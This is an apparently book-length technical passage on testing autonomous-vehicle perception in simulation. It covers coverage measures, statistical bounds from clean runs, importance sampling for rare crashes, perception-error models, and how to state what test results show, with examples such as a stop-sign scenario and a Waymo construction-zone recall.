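The tester can measure coverage by distance, without dividing the parameters into bins. The tester scales each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and looks for the setting whose nearest test is farthest away. The distance r between the two is the size of the largest gap. If all runs passed and the results are repeatable, no failure region in the space can contain a ball with a radius larger than r.

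For a grid with m evenly spaced values of each of d parameters, each in the middle of its cell, the largest gap is

r = √d / (2m)

A grid of four numerical parameters with five values each takes 625 runs, or about five hours, and gives an r of 0.2. The setting in the middle of a gap then differs from the nearest test by a tenth of the range in every parameter, which is 6 points for fog density and 4 degrees for sun height. Halving r takes 16 times as many runs, or three and a half days.

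A narrow failure region, such as the 3 cm strip in the patch example, can still lie between the tests. The measure also gives parameters that hardly affect the network the same weight as those that matter, unless the tester scales them differently.

### Traffic patterns and lists of conditions

Bins and distances cover only the parameters in the scenario program. To find kinds of scene that the program lacks, the tester can compare its scenes with recordings of real traffic. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents each scene as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each point is a road user, and each link records that one follows another, drives in a neighbouring lane or comes the other way. The researchers defined 18 common patterns and counted how many scenes contained each, using 17,000 recorded scenes from Argoverse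 2.0, a collection of drives in six US cities, and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator with randomly generated traffic.

| Pattern | Recorded scenes | CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cuts out of its lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle follows another, with no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |

CARLA underrepresented certain speeds in some of the patterns it did include. For example, in scenes with one vehicle ahead and another in the next lane, the neighbouring vehicle rarely travelled at 12 to 15 metres per second in CARLA, although this was common in the recordings.

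Defining patterns by hand also leaves gaps, and the 18 patterns accounted for only 62% of the road users. The researchers therefore trained a network that turns each graph into a list of numbers and gives similar scenes similar lists. A tester can use it to look for recorded scenes that have no close counterpart in the simulator.

The graphs describe positions, speeds, lanes and types of road user. They leave out weather, light and texture, so the same traffic at noon on a clear day and on a foggy evening gives the same graph. Anyone using them to test perception has to add these attributes.

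The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as road types, speeds and weather. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, define coverage as how much of this domain the data include. In practice, they check recorded drives against about 95 types of conflict from a US study of human drivers, such as a rear-end near miss. People label a small set of clips, a vision-language model trained on them labels many more, and a small network learns to predict the labels from data the car's perception system has already computed. Labelling errors carry over into the coverage figure. If the model wrongly labels a clip as a head-on conflict, that type looks covered even if no run has tested it.

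A claim of 100% coverage means little without a list of the parameters covered. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, report 100% coverage of the parameter space after 1,880 simulations of an evasive manoeuvre at a T-junction. The three parameters are speed, time to collision and road friction. None of them changes what a camera sees, so the result is not evidence about perception.

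### An ordinary scene that failed

Any list of freeway driving conditions would include roadworks. In June 2026, Waymo decided to recall the driving software on 3,871 vehicles because the vehicles could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

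By 29 June, Waymo had updated every vehicle that could drive without a human. Later in the year, three of its cars entered an active closure on Highway 101. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite corrective actions. Further recalls followed, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026). The later events may have had a different cause from the earlier ones.

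The road failures in the recall report show how many different situations one entry on a list can include. A tester who marks "construction zone" as covered after a clean run past a row of cones has not tested a closed ramp, or a gap between cones with another hazard nearby. The report does not describe Waymo's simulations, so it is not evidence of what they covered.

Twelve of the thirteen events in the recall report happened on two days. Cars with the same software that encounter the same closure are likely to fail together, so a count of events can overstate the number of independent failures.

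### What 2,000 clean runs show

Coverage measures give no probability of failure, but clean random runs put a limit on it, as in the earlier examples of road miles and simulated runs. If n independent runs all pass, the upper limit on the failure probability p at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 2,000 clean runs, which take about 17 hours, show at 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.15%. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean runs, or 104 days on one machine. If one of the 2,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 0.24%, and with two failures it is 0.31%.

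The tester has to set the number of runs in advance and count all of them. If the true failure probability is 0.2% per run, a batch of 2,000 runs has only a 1.8% chance of having no failures. But a tester who dismisses each failed batch as a simulator glitch and starts again has a 17% chance of getting a batch with no failures within ten attempts.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the runs came from. The stop-sign program gives one sign in ten defaced paint, so 2,000 runs include about 200 defaced signs, and the bound for those signs alone is 3/200, or 1.5%. In a district where every sign is defaced, the car's failure rate could be ten times the overall bound. More generally, if real driving produces no setting more than w times as often as the program does, the bound for real driving is w times as high, leaving aside the sim-to-real gap. Importance sampling can give a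 better estimate if the tester knows both distributions.

### Why an adaptive search gets no such bound

The runs of an active search are not independent, so the formula can be far off, as the cross-entropy example shows. In that example, each update multiplies a bucket's probability by 0.3 if none of the five best runs came from it.

Suppose the repaired car now passes everywhere in fog, though narrowly, and fails only when a high sun in clear air causes glare on the sign. Suppose these failures fill a quarter of the settings that combine the thinnest fifth of the fog range with the highest fifth of the sun range, so they cover 1% of the whole space. The chance that 2,000 uniform random runs all miss this region is about two in a billion.

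The first 50 runs of the cross-entropy search are also uniform, and they have a 60% chance of missing the region. If the five best runs keep coming from thick fog and a low sun, the chance of hitting the region falls from 1% per run to 0.09% in the second batch and 0.008% in the third. The search then has about a 58% chance of never hitting the region, whether it stops after 200 runs or 2,000. A tester who applied the formula to 2,000 clean runs would put the failure probability below 0.15%, when it is 1%.

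A valid bound therefore needs runs that the tester draws independently from the scenario program, regardless of what the active search finds. If 500 of the 2,000 runs are drawn this way and all pass, the bound is 0.6%. The other 1,500 can reveal counterexamples but don't tighten the bound. Halton points are not independent draws either, so the formula does not strictly apply to them.

### The chance that the next run shows something new

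When a search does find failures, the tester needs to know how likely it is to find new kinds. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, answers this with a simple count:

chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of independent random runs and f₁ the number of kinds of failure that occurred exactly once. Suppose 2,000 random runs include 60 failures, which the tester sorts into five groups of 40, 12, 6, 1 and 1. Two groups have a single member, so the estimate is 2/2,000, or one new kind per thousand runs.

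If we take away one of the 2,000 runs at a time, the remaining 1,999 already contain its kind of failure unless it is one of the two runs that are alone in their groups. The next run should therefore have about a 2 in 2,000 chance of showing a new kind of failure.

With only two such groups, the true chance could easily be several times higher. If every group has at least two members, the estimate is zero, but rare kinds of failure may still be missing. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts the failures. Splitting the group of 40 by paint and branch position might create several new groups of one, so the tester should fix the grouping rule before the search. Like the zero-failure bound, the formula does not work for an active search, which keeps returning to failures it has already found.

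### Measuring the risk that remains

A tester can reach 100% coverage and still not know how often the car will fail. Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the failure probability in real driving, which they call the probability of failure per scenario. If the tester divides the operational design domain into regions, it is

θ = θ₁·w₁ + θ₂·w₂ + … + θₙ·wₙ

where θᵢ is the failure probability in region i and wᵢ the share of real driving that falls there. Testing could then stop when the estimate of θ is low enough for those who assess the car's safety. The paper leaves open what value is acceptable and how to keep the shares up to date as roads change.

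The researchers also use a simple model to compare random testing with spreading tests evenly over the regions. As an example with invented figures, suppose a single fault makes the car fail in 0.1% of real scenarios, all within one of 20 regions. The tester has 1,000 runs, and engineers can repair the fault completely after one failed run.

| Share of real driving in the faulty region | Chance that random draws from real driving miss the fault | Chance that 50 tests per region miss it |
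|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 37% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 37% | 90% |

Even coverage works far better if the fault lies in a rare condition such as thick fog, but far worse if it affects a small part of a very common condition. A tester who doesn't know where the faults lie can divide the runs between the two methods. The model's assumption of perfect repairs is optimistic, as the TaxiNet retraining showed.

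Counting the faults found is a poor measure of progress because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao and colleagues cite an IBM study in which over 60% of the faults in large software systems each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

If the runs are simulated, the estimate of θ also depends on the simulator. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the failure rates from matching road and simulator tests before relying on simulation. In their invented example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) end in near misses. They calculate an 83% chance that the true rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but they require 95%, so the simulator fails. An improved simulator, with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, passes.

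A tolerance of 2 percentage points is loose when the failure rate is about 3%. The researchers note that two equal rates can also come from entirely different failures. When failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, so the check provides little evidence about the simulator.

### Stopping when the search stops learning

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a stopping rule for tests in generative simulators. The tester may stop when three conditions hold over a recent window of runs:

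1. Coverage by valid runs has almost stopped growing.
2. The runs have revealed almost no new kinds of valid failure.
3. The uncertainty interval around the estimated failure probability is narrow enough.

The share of artefacts must also be low, and no required bin may have an unresolved gap. The tester chooses all the thresholds.

Coverage here counts only what the simulator produced. Of the 360 runs requested from the generative simulator DriveArena, 304 were complete and 56 partial. One driving system, UniAD, completed 84 of 90 runs of 5 seconds but only 58 of 90 runs of 7.5 seconds. A table of requested settings would therefore have overstated coverage, especially for the longer runs.

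The researchers also examined 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator and classed 690 as artefacts. When they picked 100 events to maximise coverage alone, 58 were artefacts or otherwise invalid, and 17 were valid failures. Their own method picked 99 valid failures and no artefacts, partly because it penalises events already labelled as artefacts.

In a demonstration on a purpose-built pool of runs, the rule stopped the search after 66 runs, compared with 109 using coverage alone. This version of the rule used coverage growth, new kinds of failure and the share of artefacts, but not the width of the uncertainty interval, which is usually the hardest condition to meet. If the car fails in 5% of runs, 66 random runs give an interval of about ±5 percentage points, and narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 1,800 runs.

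The other two conditions can hold before a search has found everything, because an active sampler stuck in one region also adds no coverage and finds no new kinds of failure. Counting new kinds is hard too. When the researchers checked the labels on 141 runs, only 41% matched exactly, mainly because of disagreements over which failures were duplicates. Cui and colleagues do not claim that meeting their conditions shows a system is safe.

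### A plan for the stop sign

The tester can write down the stopping rule before the first run. Suppose the search varies fog, sun height, branch position, paint and the distance between the sign and the lane, with a budget of 4,000 runs, or about 33 hours on one machine.

| Runs | How the tester chooses them | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1,331 | Design that covers every triple at ten levels | The logs and images show that the simulator produced every requested setting |
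| 2,000 | Independent random draws from the scenario program | No failures, or a Good-Turing estimate of at most 0.1% |
| 669 | Active search with a graded margin | No new group of failures in the last 300 runs |

If the random runs miss their target, the tester can add another 2,000 but must calculate the new estimate from all 4,000, including the earlier failures. If engineers change the network, tracker or planner, the count of random runs restarts at zero, because the bound applies only to the version that produced the results.

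## Estimating how often perception failures cause crashes

After 2,000 random runs without a failure, the tester can say that the car fails at fewer than 0.15% of the stop signs that the scenario program generates. A fleet needs a much lower failure rate. Even if a car misses only one stop sign in 100,000, it runs a sign every 50,000 miles if it meets two per mile. Measuring a rate that low with plain random runs takes years of computing. Importance sampling reduces the computing time by drawing dangerous settings far more often than they occur on the road, then correcting for the oversampling.

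### Weighting each failure

The exposure distribution p gives the probability of each setting x in real driving, and the proposal distribution q gives the probability with which the tester draws it. Each failed run gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs, including passes. Suppose thick fog occurs in 1% of real approaches and the tester draws it in half of the runs. A failure in thick fog then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the car fails in 10 of 100 runs, all of them in thick fog, the estimate is 10 · 0.02 / 100 = 0.2%. This is correct because the car fails in 20% of the foggy runs and 1% of real approaches are foggy.

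The method saves more runs when failures are rarer. Suppose a single number x describes the fog, scaled so that its values on real roads follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The car runs the sign whenever x exceeds 4.265, which happens in one approach in 100,000. With n plain runs, the relative error of the estimate is

√((1 − P) / (n·P))

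where P is the failure probability. An error of 10% therefore takes about 100/P runs, or 10 million. At 30 seconds each, they would keep one machine busy for nine and a half years.

Now the tester draws x from a bell curve of the same width centred on 4.265. Half the runs fail, and each failure has weight e^(9.095 − 4.265x), which is 0.00011 at the threshold and 0.000005 at x = 5. The variance of one weighted run, divided by P², is 4.8, compared with about 100,000 for a plain run. Dividing these figures by 0.1² gives the number of runs needed for a 10% error, which is about 500 weighted runs or 10 million plain ones. The 500 weighted runs take four hours.

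### A failure region that the proposal never visits

Suppose the car also fails in the clearest air, when x is below −4, because sunlight glares off the sign. These failures occur in 3.2 of 100,000 approaches, so the true failure probability is 4.2 in 100,000. The 500 runs still give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000 with a calculated error of 10%, so nothing in the results shows that the estimate is only about a quarter of the true value.

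In theory the method is still unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over endlessly many repetitions. But that average depends on runs that land in the clear-air region, and the chance of this is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ per run, so no tester will ever see one. Such a run would have a weight of at least 200 billion.

The usual diagnostic doesn't help. The effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

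calculated over the failed runs. It estimates how many equally weighted failures would carry the same information. If one of 250 failures accounts for 90% of the total weight, the effective sample size is only 1.2, which tells the tester that the estimate rests on a single run. In the fog example it is about 86, a healthy figure, and it stays at 86 whether or not the clear-air failures exist. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn of exactly this danger when testers apply general-purpose methods to systems whose inner workings they can't analyse. Their remedy uses a classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures, which gives an estimate that may be too high but not too low. It relies on failures having a regular shape, roughly that worse conditions never turn a failure into a pass. A car that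 fails in both the thickest fog and the clearest air breaks that assumption.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit this problem by mixing the two distributions. If the tester draws a share α of the runs from a distribution aimed at known failures and the rest from the exposure distribution, no run's weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). They also derive an upper limit on the failure probability that holds at a stated confidence level. With an even mixture and 95% confidence, one term of this limit is about 17/n, where n is the number of runs, however well the proposal distribution works. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take at least 1.7 million runs, whereas 300,000 runs drawn only from the exposure distribution would be enough if none failed. A guarantee that covers unseen failure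 regions thus loses most of importance sampling's speed advantage.

Searching for the failure regions first takes less computation and guards against missing one. If a falsification search has found both the fog failures and the glare failures, the tester can build a proposal distribution by placing one bell curve over each and drawing a tenth of the runs from the exposure distribution. The estimate then covers the failures that the search found, so its quality depends on how widely the search looked. The 2,000 random runs from the stop-sign plan help little here because they have only a 6% chance of hitting the clear-air region.

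### Learning the proposal

With a real car, nobody knows a threshold like 4.265 in advance, so a program has to learn the proposal from earlier runs. The cross-entropy method can do this if the search version is changed so that, when the program refits its distribution to the runs closest to failure, it counts each run in proportion to its weight. This moves the proposal towards failures that are likely on real roads. The tester then fixes the proposal and calculates the estimate from a new batch of runs.

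*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a simulated two-kilometre stretch of highway in California. Five other cars drove according to networks trained on recordings of human drivers, and the program varied the cars' starting positions, their speeds and some of the networks' weights, about 500 numbers in all. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. For a car that drove from rendered camera images, O'Kelly and colleagues used 50,000 runs of each method to estimate the chance that the time to collision fell below each of four thresholds. The cross-entropy estimate was lower than the plain one at all four. At the 0.24-second threshold, it was 1.9 in 10,000, compared with 4.3 in 10,000 for plain sampling. Missing a region of failures would make the cross-entropy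 estimate too low, but the four events overlap, so a single chance error may explain all four differences.

Splitting avoids weights. The tester draws 1,000 settings from the exposure distribution, runs them, and keeps the 100 with the smallest margins. The largest margin among those 100 becomes the new limit. The program copies the 100 settings and changes the copies slightly, accepting changes only if the margin stays below the limit and the copies still follow the exposure distribution. The process then repeats with the new settings. If a tenth of the settings survive each round and the fifth round reaches failure, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. This takes about 5,000 settings, plus the runs needed to test the changed copies.

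Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used splitting to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that ran its own perception on images from CARLA. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that plain sampling would need. The estimate covers highway traffic without a human ready to take over, and the artificial images may have caused some of the failures. Splitting can also miss a failure region. If the car passes with large margins in clear air until glare suddenly blinds it, the program discards the clear-air settings in the first round and can miss the failures caused by glare.

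Bridge sampling replaces the hard cut-offs with a series of distributions that shift gradually from ordinary driving to failures. Neighbouring distributions overlap, so the program can use runs from both to estimate the ratio between them, then multiply the ratios to estimate the probability of failure. This makes better use of each run, but it too can miss a region that none of its early runs approached.

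### Modelling perception errors

Most studies of this kind vary the behaviour of other road users and give the planner the true positions of objects, with or without random noise, so they can't estimate how often fog or glare causes a crash. Including the perception network requires rendering camera images for every run, which made O'Kelly and colleagues' runs about 15 times slower.

A perception-error model replaces the perception network in simulation and needs no images. To build one for the stop sign, the tester runs the real network on recorded approaches and logs for each frame the distance, the fog, the sun, how much of the sign is hidden, and whether the network detected it. The tester then fits a small statistical model that predicts the probability of detection from the logged conditions. For each simulated frame, the simulator uses this probability to draw at random whether the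 car sees the sign.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, built such a model for the YOLOv3 detector from 37,498 labelled objects in the KITTI recordings. The model's inputs were each object's type, position and angle, and how much of the object was hidden. They used the model in CARLA to test a car that follows another at 70 km/h and has to brake when the car in front stops. A run counted as a crash if the gap fell below 2 metres.

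| How the program drew the detections | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the error model | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% chance of detection at any distance | 100 | 77 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 50% chance of detection at any distance | 1,000 | 748 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned chance that depends on distance | 100 | 52 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The proposal with a 50% chance of detection caused the most crashes but gave by far the worst estimate, some 33 orders of magnitude below the one from the learned proposal. It made the detector miss the other car even at distances where a miss does no harm, so its crashes were extremely unlikely sequences with tiny weights. The learned proposal kept normal detection rates while the cars were far apart and lowered them only where braking became urgent. The 50% proposal's reported standard error for the 100 runs was 18% of its estimate, compared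 with 76% for the learned proposal, so the worse estimate looked more precise.

Even the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is of little use for judging a real car, because the model draws each frame independently given the object's position. To illustrate how rare failures are, Innes and Ramamoorthy use a detector that is right in 99% of frames and has to miss an obstacle for a second, or 20 frames, to cause a crash. If errors are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But errors tend to occur in neighbouring frames. Suppose the detector is still right in 99% of frames, but after a miss it has a 90% chance of missing the next frame too. The probability of missing 20 given frames in a row is then 0.01 · 0.9¹⁹, or about 1 in 740, which is 37 orders of magnitude higher than with independent errors.

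An error model therefore has to learn from video. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) lists many models that link errors over time and one that takes the weather into account. *EMPERROR* (2024) uses a generative model of perception errors to probe planners. The tester can check any error model by comparing how long misses last in its output and in the recordings. If the recordings contain 40 cases of six or more misses in a row and the model produces two in the same number of approaches, its crash estimates will be far too low. The tester should also check that the model covers false detections. The error model for YOLOv3 covers only misses, so it can't cause phantom braking.

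A model also can't reproduce errors caused by conditions that its training data don't describe. Innes and Ramamoorthy note that the KITTI labels leave out time of day, weather and reflections, all of which affect a detector. Their model scored only 0.78 at predicting which objects the detector would find, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The tester can use thousands of quick runs with the error model to learn which fog densities and sun heights are dangerous, then make the final 500 runs with rendered images and the real network. In those runs, the tester can oversample only the scene parameters, because the real network now determines what is detected. The proposal doesn't have to be accurate, since the weights correct for it. Mistakes in the error model can therefore affect how many runs the estimate needs, but they no longer enter the estimate directly.

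### The Driving Intelligence Test

The best-developed crash-rate estimate comes from the University of Michigan. In 2023, Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to challenge the car under test at critical moments, which sped up testing by orders of magnitude. Liu and colleagues built on this work to create the Driving Intelligence Test, first described in 2025 and published in revised form in 2026.

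The test starts with ordinary traffic on a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Simulated drivers that follow standard car-following and lane-changing models never crash, so Liu and colleagues gave each driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. They then adjusted the error probabilities until the mix of crashes matched police data. The simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for human drivers in Michigan. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu and colleagues tuned the error probabilities to the same five years of crash data used for the comparison.

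At each moment the program identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test. To do this, it multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre by the chance that it leads to a crash. The program has no access to the tested car's internal workings, so it estimates that chance using a model of human driving in the car's place. It then makes the dangerous manoeuvre 3,000 times as likely, up to a limit of 10% at junctions and 1% elsewhere, while all other vehicles drive as usual. If a driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of running a red light at a given moment, the test raises this to 3% and gives any resulting crash a weight of about 1/3,000, apart from small corrections for the moments when the driver behaved normally.

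The crash rate given earlier for Autoware.Universe, about one per 330 miles, comes from roughly 3,500 simulated laps that took 936 hours of computing. The laps also exposed faults. In one roundabout, the car replanned its path around a merging vehicle and then got stuck, a fault the Autoware developers have since fixed. The car also failed to slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way. At a green light, it stopped in the junction because its prediction module didn't account for a crossing car's red light.

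None of these crashes involved a perception failure, because Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true state of every object, both in simulation and on the real track, where a Lincoln drove among virtual cars. They tested in the daytime, in sunny or cloudy weather, at up to 30 mph. The estimate therefore covers planning and control in good weather, and Autoware would probably crash more often if it had to detect objects with real cameras. The estimate also leaves out laps in which the car got stuck. The 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper report the same crash rate from the same number of laps and hours, so the figure probably describes the software as it was in 2025.

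The tester could include perception in the test by adding rendered sensor data, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or a perception-error model. Either would require exposure data for fog, light and dirt on the lens as well as for traffic.

### Errors in the exposure distribution

An estimated crash rate can only be as accurate as the exposure distribution used to calculate it, a point O'Kelly and colleagues make about their own estimates. If real roads have twice as many foggy approaches as the tester assumed, fog will cause twice as many failures as estimated, and more simulated runs will not reveal the error.

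The problem is worse for rare settings, because their frequency depends on the far end of the distribution. In the fog example, suppose the true standard deviation of x is 1.1 instead of 1. With this 10% error, the car fails in 5.3 of 100,000 approaches, more than five times the estimate. In 1,000 recorded approaches, the thickest fog would typically be around x = 3.2, so the frequency of fog above 4.265 has to be extrapolated from the shape of the curve.

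Combinations of conditions cause similar errors. Suppose 2% of drives are in fog and 10% are on wet roads. If fog and wet roads were independent, 0.2% of drives would have both, but if half of the foggy drives are on wet roads, 1% do. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulating the Unseen* that simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently, and so produce too few of the most dangerous combinations, such as a slippery road, poor visibility and late braking.

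Estimating crashes from missed stop signs requires more exposure figures. If a car meets two stop signs per mile, runs one in 100,000, and meets crossing traffic at one in 50 of the signs it runs, it crashes 0.4 times per million miles from this cause. The rate of crossing traffic should come from traffic in fog, which may be lighter and slower than average.

The human crash rate used for comparison has errors too. According to Li and colleagues, police reports miss 30% to 40% of minor crashes. If the Michigan data missed 40% of all crashes, the human rate would be 5 per million miles instead of 3, and a driving system with a rate of 4 would look worse than human drivers when it was actually better. A simulator also records every contact, including bumps below 5 mph that might never reach a police report. But missing reports can also make the system look safer than it is, because simulated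 drivers tuned only to reported crashes make too few mistakes and so expose the car under test to too few dangerous situations.

Some safety targets build in a margin for such errors. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, includes an example for automatic emergency braking. As Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain, the system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. The average distance between such collisions is

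B = M / A

where M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A the number of rear-end collisions. The standard suggests using a high estimate of M and a low one of A, which makes the target stricter. If B is a million miles, showing at 95% confidence that the system meets the target takes about 3 million miles without a false intervention. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce this mileage, including simulation, and found that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

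With importance sampling, the tester can update the estimate when exposure data improve without running new simulations, if the log contains each run's setting and its proposal probability. The tester calculates new weights from the corrected exposure distribution. Repeating the calculation for a range of plausible distributions also shows how much the uncertainty in exposure matters. In the fog example, the tester can report a range of 1 to 5 failures per 100,000 approaches, for standard deviations between 1 and 1.1, instead of one figure with a 10% error. This works as long as the proposal covered the settings that the new distribution makes more common.

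### Attacks have no frequency to weight by

The weight p(x)/q(x) has no meaning for a sticker that an attacker puts on a stop sign. There is no equivalent of weather records for estimating the probability of such a sticker, and past attacks are a poor guide because attackers respond to what works. If a new pattern fools a widely used detector, it could appear on hundreds of signs within a week. Assigning attacks a small probability would hide almost any weakness to them in the average.

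The tester can still use the patch search described earlier to estimate the worst-case probability of a crash given an attack. Importance sampling over fog, sun and traffic reduces the number of runs needed for each sticker. The tester then needs to report two separate figures, for example 0.4 crashes per million miles from natural causes, and a crash in up to 3% of approaches to a sign with a sticker of at most 20 cm. Adding them would require the number of attacked signs per mile, which the tester can vary as an assumption but can't estimate from driving data.

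## Stating what the search is evidence for

A report on the stop-sign tests may contain four kinds of result: a counterexample that recurred on a test track, an active search that found no failures, a set of random runs with no failures, and a weighted failure rate. Each supports a different claim, and each claim depends on assumptions that the runs cannot confirm.

| Result | Claim it supports | What must also be true |
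|---|---|---|
| Confirmed counterexample | The car does not always stop in the stated space | The setting lies in the space, the violation matters, and the failure recurs on a real road |
| Fruitless active search | The car probably has no failures of the kinds this search is good at finding | The search finds such failures reliably, and the simulator reproduces them |
| n clean random runs | The car fails in fewer than about 3/n of the settings the program draws (95% confidence) | The draws are independent, the tester fixed n in advance, and the simulator does not hide failures |
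| Weighted failure rate | The car fails about this often on real roads | The exposure distribution is right, the proposal reaches every important failure region, and failures are as frequent in the simulator as in reality |

All four claims apply only to the software version tested, but an old counterexample is still worth rerunning after an update.

The counterexample requires the simulator to be accurate at only one setting, which a few track runs can check. The other results require that the simulator not miss real failures anywhere in the search space, and checking every setting on a track would cost too much.

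Zhao and colleagues borrow a distinction from software engineering between debug testing and acceptance testing. Debug testing looks for faults and usually ignores how often each input occurs in use. Acceptance testing draws its inputs from expected use to judge whether a product is good enough to release. A falsification search is a debug test, so a search that finds no failures can't support a release without further argument.

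### When finding nothing is evidence

If a search would very probably have found a failure had there been one, finding none is a reason to believe that there is none. Let q be the probability, before the search, that a failure exists, and D the probability that the search finds it if it does. If the search never reports a false failure, the probability that one exists after a fruitless search is

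q′ = q·(1 − D) / (1 − q·D)

Suppose the probability q that the perception system has a fault is 50% before a search, and the search finds no failures. If the search had a probability D = 90% of exposing such a fault, q falls to 9%. If D was 50%, q falls to 33%, and if D was 10%, it falls only to 47%. The tester therefore needs an estimate of D, and can get one by planting known faults. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they insert errors into a program and count how many the tests catch.

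For the stop sign, the tester can alter the system so that it misses the sign in a small region of the space, such as one covering a tenth of the range of each of fog, sun height and branch position, or 0.1% of the space. The tester then runs the same search with the same budget on the altered system, and does this 20 times with the region in a different place each time. If the search finds 18 of the 20 faults, D is about 90% for faults of this size, and at least 72% at 95% confidence.

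The stop-sign plan allotted 669 runs to the active search. The same number of uniform random runs would hit a planted region covering 0.1% of the search space about half the time, and one covering 1% in 99.9% of trials. Finding faults as large as 1% would therefore show almost nothing about the quality of the search.

The tester should also plant both abrupt and gradual faults. If the altered system loses the sign abruptly at the edge of the region, the satisfaction value can't guide the search there. If the detection distance shrinks gradually towards the middle of the region, an active search can follow the decline. Suppose the search finds 19 of 20 gradual faults and 7 of 20 abrupt ones. A search that finds no failures would then be good evidence against a weakness that grows gradually, as with thickening fog, but poor evidence against one that appears suddenly, as with glare.

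The most basic objection to this argument is that a large neural network almost certainly fails somewhere in a continuous space of scenes, so q is close to 1 before the search starts. With q = 99.9% and D = 90%, a search that finds no failures only lowers the probability to 99%. A search is more informative about a narrower claim, that no failure region covers more than 0.1% of the space, because that claim could easily be true or false. Smaller regions then need a separate argument, such as the bound from random runs.

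Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones because a person invented them, so real faults make better tests. The tester can run the search on an earlier release whose failures engineers have since repaired, or on a network trained without any images of faded signs. Neither test covers kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet, so D remains an estimate for known kinds. The tester might also tune the search until it finds the planted faults. A colleague can prevent this by choosing the regions after the tester has fixed the sampler, its options and the budget.

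Planting faults cannot show how well the simulator reproduces real failures, because the tester builds the faults into the simulated system. Suppose only 70% of the real car's failures also occur in simulation. A search with D = 90% would then detect 63% of the real car's failures, and a search that found nothing would lower q from 50% to 27% instead of 9%. Testers can estimate the percentage of real failures that occur in simulation only from recordings and track tests.

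Two assessors may also start from different values of q, so the tester can report D and let each reader supply q. For failure rates, Zhao and colleagues describe a stricter method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the part of the prior belief that evidence supports, and the calculation uses whichever full prior consistent with that part gives the least favourable answer.

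The argument is weakest against attackers, because they do not have to use the tester's method. A search over stickers that finds no failures is evidence only about attacks it could have found. For example, Hingun and colleagues' stronger attack tripled the success rate against one adversarially trained detector.

### Combining tests with proofs and supplier guarantees

Simulation is rarely the only evidence. A radar supplier may guarantee a certain accuracy, and an engineer may be able to prove that a short piece of braking code is correct. An assurance case is a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool built on Scenic that calculates a probability for the whole argument. The user splits the system into components and gives each a contract stating what it guarantees under certain assumptions. Simulation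 runs, a proof checked by the program Lean 4, or an outside assumption can support a contract.

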